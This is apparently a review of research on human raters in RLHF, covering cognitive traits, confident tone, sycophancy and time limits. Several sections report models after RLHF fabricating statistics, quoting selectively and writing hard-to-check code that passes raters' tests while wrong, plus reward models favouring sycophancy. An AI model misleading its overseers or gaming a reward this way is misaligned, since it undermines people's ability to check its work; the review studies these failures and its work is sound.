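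The simulated system was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and advised replacing something else. Some workers saw its advice straight away with an explanation, and one version of this added a note when the system was uncertain. Others had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

On meals where the advice was wrong, workers who saw it straight away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for workers with an obstacle and 49% for workers with no AI help. So the obstacles recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all meals, including those with good advice, the obstacles made no significant difference.

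The researchers had also given the workers four items from the need for cognition scale, and they split the sample at the median score. The table shows which ingredient each half chose to remove when the advice was wrong. The percentages are model estimates, so they don't add up to exactly 100.

| Need for cognition | How the advice appeared | Right ingredient | Followed the advice | Another wrong ingredient |
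|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Straight away | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| High | With an obstacle | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low | Straight away | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Low | With an obstacle | 26% | 37% | 39% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the obstacles helped people high in need for cognition more. They rely mainly on a stricter measure, which required people to pick both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On that measure, the high half rose significantly, from 2% to 11%, while the low half's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But a gain that is significant in only one half doesn't show that the obstacles helped that half more. The difference between the two gains is 6 points, about one and a half times its standard error by a rough calculation from the published figures. Picking the right ingredient is also closer to catching the AI's mistake, and on that measure the gains were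 similar (21 and 17 points) and significant in both halves.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* provides some support for their conclusion. It reports two experiments in which people received suggested solutions, some of them incorrect. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations. Partial explanations, which left people some of the work, reduced overreliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations, which gave people more to check, reduced it more.

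The direct effect in the meal experiment is harder to interpret because the advice was worth following on three meals out of four. Over all the meals, the high half picked the right ingredient 67% of the time and the low half 44%, but when the advice was wrong and arrived straight away, the high half did no better.

The half of participants with higher need for cognition followed wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower half. Buçinca and colleagues don't test this gap, but it is more than three times its standard error. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment for the claim that people with a lower need for cognition are more likely to overrely on AI, but the table shows the reverse for advice that appeared straight away.

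When the low half didn't follow the bad advice, they mostly picked another wrong ingredient, so they weren't seeing through it. High scorers' mistakes usually went in the direction the AI suggested, whereas low scorers' mistakes were more scattered, which is close to the distinction between systematic and random error. If raters behaved the same way, people who like thinking could give better labels overall and still push more consistently towards a wrong answer that comes with a plausible explanation. However, a preference comparison has only two options, so a careless rater who picks at random will be right half the time. A task with ten options therefore can't show how large the effect on a reward model would be.

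How much people like a prompt is a poor guide to whether it works. The half of participants with the higher need for cognition trusted the AI less when there was an obstacle and preferred not to use it that way, while the lower half didn't mind. In the writing experiment, participants rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, although the combination didn't make them significantly more accurate than no prompt. A company that asked its raters which interface they preferred might well drop the one that was helping them catch errors.

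### Obvious errors and subtle ones

The largest of these experiments comes closer to what raters do, because participants judged a language model's answers to ordinary questions. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 Americans nine questions each, with answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were correct, three contained a minor hallucination (a false statement by the model) and three a major one. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and then said how confident they were in the rating. A third saw only the question and answer, a third also saw three search results, and the rest had to run a search themselves.

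Need for cognition was related to accuracy ratings only for answers with major hallucinations. High scorers rated those answers as less accurate (F = 5.789, p = 0.016), but their ratings of minor hallucinations (p = 0.80) and correct answers (p = 0.91) were similar to other raters'. The paper gives no regression coefficient, but converting the F value gives a correlation of about −0.10, so the trait accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in ratings of major hallucinations.

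Search results lowered the average accuracy rating of major hallucinations from 3.01 to about 2.64, whether or not participants ran the search. By a rough calculation, that is nearly four times the effect of being one standard deviation higher in need for cognition. The average rating of minor hallucinations fell from 3.66 to about 3.4, so people still considered them more accurate than not, even though about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer.

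Nahar and colleagues suggest that people need ability as well as motivation to catch subtle errors. This seems plausible, since a person can enjoy thinking about an answer for several minutes without knowing that one of its details is wrong. But they included need for cognition as a control variable, so their analysis doesn't show whether high scorers made better use of the search results.

High scorers were also more confident in all their ratings, including those that were no better than other people's. This could matter for preference data. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest preference. If confident raters mark stronger preferences, a filter like that will keep more of their labels, whether or not those labels are more accurate.

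Other experiments give little reason to expect a large direct effect. When people judged loan applications with AI help, those low and high in need for cognition didn't differ significantly in accuracy. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a survey-style experiment that researchers at Beijing Normal University ran with 1,000 students. A general willingness to think mattered more for scepticism towards ChatGPT than the wish to check a particular claim. But sceptics can doubt correct answers too, so greater scepticism doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors.

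The quality of a text may matter more than the traits of its readers. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people were significantly more likely to answer a critical-thinking question correctly when the model's explanation was correct, and wrong explanations often led them to make the same error. The length of the explanation didn't reliably improve their answers.

How people behave while reading may be more informative than how they describe themselves beforehand. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used the replies to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People whose final work contained less of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit what they pasted. Some of those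 who were misled had hesitated and asked the same chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted its answer.

### The experiment that is still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured raters' need for cognition, given them preference comparisons with known errors and trained separate reward models on the choices of high and low scorers. The closest work is mostly theoretical. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation, and that the reward model then learns this preference. This hypothesis concerns a temporary state and tone rather than a stable trait and factual errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices don't reflect any stable preference, which would make ratings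 inconsistent regardless of the rater's personality.

The missing experiment wouldn't be especially hard to design. Researchers would measure need for cognition and a relevant ability to separate their effects. High and low scorers would judge the same pairs, with half of each group prompted to think. The researchers would then train one reward model per group on equal numbers of labels and test all the models on the same new pairs, which Malaviya and colleagues didn't do with their question-answering models. The main result would be each model's reward margin between the correct answer and the flawed one.

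Some of the material already exists. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems, with expert notes on where the flawed solutions go wrong. It was built to test methods of overseeing AI.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the errors | Can raters compare two answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers checked them | Yes, one correct and one flawed |
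| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote or edited most of them | Yes, one correct and one flawed |
| CELS | 113 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Yes, but either argument may contain errors |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4 made its own mistakes | No, there is one model answer per question |
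| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 added a bug to half of the programs | Only between arguments for and against each program |

The first two datasets are the most suitable because they pair a correct solution with a flawed one for each question and record the step where the error occurs. Researchers could therefore ask raters to point to the error, and separate those who found it from those who guessed correctly or preferred the correct solution for its layout. CELS is messier because its reviewers marked 1,102 of the 1,938 sentences about Lojban as flawed, so a rater who rejects an argument for containing an error may be rejecting the one with the right conclusion.

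Together, the first two provide only 286 pairs, and reward models usually learn from many thousands. Having fifty people judge each pair would measure the raters well but still give a reward model very few different answers to learn from. It would make more sense to use these pairs as the test set and create a larger training set in the same way.

The bigger problem is that the items may be too difficult. Recchia and colleagues asked the experts who edited the GPQA solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool non-experts, even ones with a calculator and time to search the internet. Trained clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each of the medical questions, with internet access, and their answers matched the official ones only about 51% to 59% of the time. If ordinary raters can only guess on such items, those high and low in need for cognition will perform equally badly, and the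 experiment will find no effect of the trait even if one exists on easier material. Researchers would need to pilot the pairs and keep those that only some raters get right.

The medical dataset also contains an accidental test of a much simpler intervention than a forcing function, which is telling raters how often to expect an error. After 149 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of this set right. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). These rates barely changed for the other clinicians, who shared a second set of judgments. The warning came at a fixed point instead of at random, so the later questions may have differed in some other way, but a warning like this is easy enough to include in the experiment.

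## Confident wording and the factual errors raters overlook

The clinicians who heard that the model got most of their questions wrong had good reason to distrust a plausible answer, but most raters get no such warning. They would have to look up a date or a dosage to check it, but they can tell immediately whether an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone affects how many factual errors raters notice. Their raters saw answers in pairs but judged each one separately, so the task was similar but not identical to preference comparison.

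### What an overall score reflects

In the first experiment, workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, judged 900 answers. Each answer responded to a request to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest.

One group scored each answer from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether the answer contained each of ten errors: harmful content, bad grammar, stepping outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers then estimated how many points each error took off the score:

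score = a − w1E1 − w2E2 − … − w10E10

Here a is the predicted score of an answer with no errors, each E is 1 if a particular error is present and 0 if not, and each w is that error's weight. They used Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets weak ones to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones.

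The people giving scores may not have noticed the falsehoods, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they consider falsehoods minor. The regression also relied on error marks from other workers, who agreed least on factual errors. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. Inconsistent marks usually shrink a regression weight, even when the error matters a great deal. The four zero weights are weak evidence too, because those errors were the rarest.

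Hosking and colleagues also paired some answers with an answer to an unrelated request. Workers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and contradictions, although neither depends on the request. An obvious fault seems to have made them see others. A good first impression could presumably hide faults.

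### Changing the tone

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. They collected 1,500 answers, including some written without a style instruction. Crowdworkers marked errors as before, and the researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves as a stand-in for expert judgment. The table shows the percentage of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

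| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how many errors the crowdworkers marked.

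The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 answers per style, so the differences are uncertain. The gap between the two groups is about 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. By a rough calculation, that difference is a little over twice its standard error. Neither style differs reliably from answers written without a style instruction, so the experiment can't show whether assertive wording makes raters miss more errors or cautious wording makes them catch more.

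The style instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong, and the models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% without an instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each answer.

Individual workers probably caught more errors than the table suggests. In the first experiment, and apparently in the second, four workers marked each answer and the researchers kept the most common verdict, so an error that only one worker spotted went unrecorded. If each worker had a 30% chance of catching any given error and never raised a false alarm, the combined marks would record about 22% of errors, counting ties as half. That is close to the 21% that the first row implies. For assertive answers, the same calculation implies that each worker had just under a 20% chance of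 catching an error. That rate is still poor, but a majority vote can discard correct marks from the few raters who checked.

### Why tone can replace a check

The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned 60 pence for marking errors in a pair of answers and 30 pence if they only gave scores. Median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes when marking errors and less than a minute and a half when only scoring, which could be too short to verify even one difficult fact.

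A rater who doesn't check an answer still has to give a verdict, and can judge it by its tone, length, layout and vocabulary. This is reasonable, since people who know a subject often do speak with more confidence, and a longer answer may well be more complete. But a language model can write just as confidently when it is wrong. Raters who rely on the same cue will then make systematic errors, and a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward the cue.

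The effort of looking things up can't be the only reason crowdworkers miss errors, though. They marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes only careful reading, so the workers were either skimming or letting a good impression influence their judgment.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. When the researchers changed the tone of the answers, assertive ones scored slightly higher than usual and cautious ones scored lowest, which suggests that the correlation isn't only due to good answers sounding more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues rightly call this preliminary evidence about the effect of RLHF, since the models differed in many other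 ways.

One fairly cheap remedy is to have raters look for specific errors before giving a score. Workers who did this gave scores that tracked nearly every error more closely than the scores from workers who didn't. Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores.

### Formatting, citations and length in real choices

Later work on actual preference comparisons shows similar leanings, though they vary widely between datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automatically identified features that distinguish paired answers and estimated how each related to the rater's choice, holding length constant. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In Anthropic's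 data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. Definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher on Reddit, but in another dataset, PRISM, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral was associated with a win rate 8 points lower.

The team had filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, so these raters weren't necessarily overlooking errors. Many people prefer a clear layout. Citations are a better test of whether raters overlook errors, because a reader can check whether a source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on answers from models with web search. In a model of users' choices, citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was 0.27, so they helped an answer almost as much. Citations that contradicted the claim had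 no significant effect. Anthropic's crowdworkers had made a similar mistake when they preferred answers with dead links.

Some groups of raters do better. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attached to the text. They also favoured long answers less, with a length coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, and preferred fewer citations in total. It is hard to say whether these people were more careful or just knew the subject better, since the questions differed too.

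*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* studied whether people miss errors in answers, which is a separate question from whether they prefer long ones. Its 24 participants, mostly professionals, judged whether AI answers to 15 reasoning problems were correct. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion attached to otherwise intact reasoning, so a reader could catch the error without looking anything up. The table gives the estimated chance of correctly rejecting a wrong answer.

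| Length of wrong answer | Estimated accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

The intervals are wide and overlap. The researchers formed the three groups afterwards from word counts, which leaves only two or three wrong answers per length on average, so one unusually easy item could have produced the peak in the middle. Longer answers also took more time to read, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time. The longest answer had only 150 words. The experiment does suggest that pay alone won't solve the problem, because participants earned $70 an hour and still accepted most of the short and long wrong answers.

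### From human leanings to reward models

A reward model may favour a cue more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with *Cascading Biases*, tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to change nothing else. People and four public reward models then judged the same 100 pairs of answers for each feature.

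People preferred the longer version 34% of the time, while reward models preferred it 60% of the time. People preferred the version with more jargon 21% of the time, and reward models 48%. Both people and reward models chose the more structured version in about 90% of pairs. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

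Part of the explanation is probably that cues are correlated in ordinary data. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in that data, and a reward model can't easily separate their effects on the vote. The human judges in the experiment saw the jargon almost in isolation from other cues. They also had good reason to take care, since they had to give a detailed justification and were told that the researchers would reject careless work. Raters working under a quota might have liked the padding more.

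Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been given more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear for jargon and vagueness, but for length it was only 3.4 points, and the confidence interval easily included zero.

Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a padded version of it at about 480 words, and a wrong answer of about 180 words. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

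The bias toward confident wording has been harder to correct. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with a hedge, which rewards false confidence.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also spot agreement without doing any research. A common explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is that raters reward it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on three datasets of human choices. An AI grader judged how valid the user's claim was and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the answer that agreed more with the claim than the one that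 agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. Chatbot Arena's figure of 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is worrying, but the result doesn't recur in the other two datasets.

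Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how raters' preference for agreement gets into the reward. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it can teach a reward model to score agreement higher, and a few comparisons in which nearly all raters chose the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly favoured agreement. They then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set where the user held a false belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

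They suspect the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, since a rater who holds a misconception will tend to approve of an answer that repeats it. That is plausible but untested, and it can't by itself explain the differences in the table, because raters in all three datasets started their own conversations.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models only on questions they could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models endorsed it 24% to 63% of the time. However, reward models don't always exaggerate human preferences. In the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, which matters because many teams now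 use AI judgments in place of human raters.

### Which raters miss the errors?

These studies provide little evidence about which raters are misled by a cue. Hosking and colleagues report error rates for groups of workers, not for individuals. The workers who marked errors also scored the same answers, so a reanalysis could in principle test whether those who missed factual errors gave confident answers higher scores, but the paper doesn't include one. Bharadwaj and colleagues limited each person to three judgments per feature, which is sensible for avoiding fatigue but far too few to measure a habit. Neither paper reports participants' need for cognition or cognitive reflection. Public preference datasets often can't fill this gap either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that they don't reliably identify raters and usually omit workload, breaks and time on task.

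The Community Alignment dataset lets researchers follow individual raters. Movva and colleagues used a few of each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued particular features, which improved predictions of their other choices. So raters seem to differ consistently in what they reward, at least on matters of taste. The same method could show whether the people who most favour headings and bold type also miss more factual errors. Researchers would have to add answer pairs with known errors, because the text representations the method relies on are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

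## Time limits and the approval of wrong answers and code

A rater who judges an answer by its tone or layout may have no time for anything else. In a fairly short preference comparison, the prompt and both answers might come to 350 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a rater needs about 88 seconds to read them once. A two-minute limit would leave 32 seconds to check the facts, weigh the answers and enter a choice. Two answers of 600 words each would take five minutes to read.

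Companies publish little about the time limits they set. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture, two firms whose staff reviewed answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Bloomberg also saw documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. According to a passage quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*, workers without specialist knowledge had to judge answers on medication doses and state laws. Three minutes was the shortest deadline and may not have been common, and this evidence is more than three years old.

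Paying raters per comparison can make them hurry even without a deadline. Suppose a company pays 34 cents per comparison. A rater who reads each 350-word comparison once and chooses immediately will finish 41 an hour and earn about $14. One who spends an extra minute checking each comparison will finish about 24 and earn about $8.30.

### Three minutes for a long passage

Raters also had three minutes per answer in the reading task of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The study had people judge answers the model gave before and after RLHF, to test whether the training made it more accurate or only more convincing. Raters marked each answer as right or wrong rather than choosing which of several answers they preferred.

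The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Raters saw the passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes, so raters could read about a fifth of it in the three minutes they had. In the programming task, raters had 10 minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

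These raters were probably more careful than most. The team hired 45 experienced readers through Upwork and kept 35 after a training round, dropping people who were often wrong, especially those who agreed blindly with the model. The team also kept 10 of 20 programmers, all students. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence, and $1 for a wrong one.

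The table shows what changed after RLHF. The researchers counted false approvals only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two rates cover the same questions.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
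| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed, and with the Chatbot Arena reward model it fell by 1.8 points. As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward only for correct answers. Those models became more accurate, and false approvals increased much less.

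The reading raters did only a little better than chance before RLHF, and in one case did worse than chance after it. Worse-than-chance accuracy is a sign of systematic error, which extra raters wouldn't remove. Raters also approved more of the wrong reading answers with full confidence after RLHF, so dropping low-confidence judgments wouldn't remove those mistakes.

Raters put at least as much effort into checking the RLHF-trained model's output. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

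### The answers and programs that got through

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One started out supporting answer A and ended up supporting answer B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence looked better, though some of it was invented. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the rater approved the answer because of them. Other arguments quoted the passage selectively, which is harder to catch than an invented quotation because a rater who checks the passage will find the quoted words there.

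Such errors might be easier to notice in a preference comparison. A rater who sees two contradictory answers at least knows that something needs checking, whereas these raters saw an argument for only one side. But if both arguments are fluent and the passage is too long to read, the rater may still choose by style.

The programming task shows more directly how raters' shortcuts can shape a model. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To approximate a rater's approval, Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' judgments. Those judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct.

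The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. For one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but the rater only noticed that the original model's program was wrong. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, which raters struggled to follow, so they had to rely on their tests. Its programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

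However, the researchers built this shortcut into the reward by hand, so no reward model learned it from hurried raters' choices. The result shows what happens when the reward depends only on what such raters check.

### Missing text in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the study's code. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's judgment. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. Because the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the language model could improve little except its persuasiveness. When they reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the language model learned to pick the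 same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. The missing passage therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not everything, because even without the passage the newer model's reward no longer rose while its accuracy fell.

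The critics reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. The programming results may be sounder. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the original team replies that it withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who can't check a long article in the time available, and that cutting text short is common among companies with less computing power. The first point is partly reasonable, but the actual raters had three minutes with the passage, and a rater's lack of time doesn't prevent the language model from reading it.

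The study is therefore weak evidence that well-run RLHF makes models more misleading. Its evidence about the raters is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the model came to write its arguments. Selected, experienced readers who were offered a bonus for accuracy approved about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments for them were fluent.

### Why a fixed limit can't show the effect of hurry

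Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage both before and after RLHF, so the limit can't explain why false approvals rose. The study also doesn't show how many false approvals a longer limit would have prevented. With 15 minutes to check the passage, most raters might have rejected the wrong answers, or the arguments might still have convinced them.

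More time might have helped. The official answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, so patient readers can evidently answer the questions. But those people answered the questions themselves instead of judging an argument written to persuade them, and each official answer combined several opinions.

The study also doesn't show how hurried labels affect a reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from judgments made without a time limit in an earlier project, and the hurried judgments were used only to measure the result.

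### Experiments that change the time

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to give similar people different amounts of time. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, did this with logic puzzles. Participants read a list of rules and had to choose the best medicine for a sick alien. A simulated AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

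In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes with or without timers. One timer showed how much of the 20 minutes remained, and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the second timer ran out, its numbers only turned red and went negative, so it put pressure on people without enforcing a limit. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed. Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing an acceptable one scored 0.5.

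| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance, without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timers | Average score, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before people decided | 41%, 59% | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 |
| After a first decision | 36%, 44% | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| A random mix, including no advice | 50%, 44% | 76, 54 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Never | not applicable | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 |

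The first row is the most relevant to raters, because they also see the AI's answer before forming their own. In that condition, people took almost half as long with the timers, and the timers raised overreliance on poor recommendations by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Some of this overreliance was less serious than approving a wrong answer, since half of the poor recommendations were acceptable medicines.

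Their average score hardly fell, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time. A company that looks only at its raters' overall accuracy could miss a similar problem. If most of the answers they see are correct, hurried raters can have a respectable overall accuracy while approving many more of the wrong ones.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase (51% without timers and 56% with them, p = 0.13). Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working under time pressure, they kept their faster pace when the timers were gone, which would hide some of the effect. If raters do the same, relaxing the deadline for one difficult batch may not slow them down.

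People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the main experiment tended to do so in the second half too. Need for cognition didn't significantly predict overreliance, though the researchers measured it with only four questions and the puzzles may have engaged everyone. A company might therefore learn more about a rater's tendency to accept bad answers from a trial period than from a short personality questionnaire.

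Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time for the first decision had no consistent effect on reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. Hurried people may stick with whichever answer came first, which would explain both sets of results. If so, asking raters to write down their own answer before they see the model's would help most under tight deadlines, although it would also take some of their time.

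### When a limit improves the labels

Some experiments on a simpler kind of rating found that time limits did no harm or even helped. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers judged how relevant news articles were to a search topic, and the researchers compared their majority verdicts with labels from an earlier project. For American workers, agreement averaged a kappa of about 0.50 without a time limit and 0.61 when each article stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. The researchers put the best time at 25 to 30 seconds.

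But the time limit made most people look at the article for longer. Without it, half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less, and more than 70% took less than 25 seconds. In the version that worked best, the article disappeared after a fixed time and workers couldn't move on sooner. The benefit was smaller when workers could answer early.

The exact best time limit is also uncertain. American workers' agreement was 0.54 at 25 seconds, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, on only 40 articles. The batches with and without time limits ran separately, so differences between the workers may have affected the results.

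In one comparison, using more workers did not make up for giving each of them less time. Twenty-five workers who each saw an article for six seconds took the same total paid time as five workers who each saw it for 30 seconds. The larger group's verdicts agreed less well with the earlier labels, among both American workers (0.54 compared with 0.61) and Indian workers (0.38 compared with 0.50). Extra votes should cancel out much of the random error, so the hurried workers may have been making some of the same mistakes.

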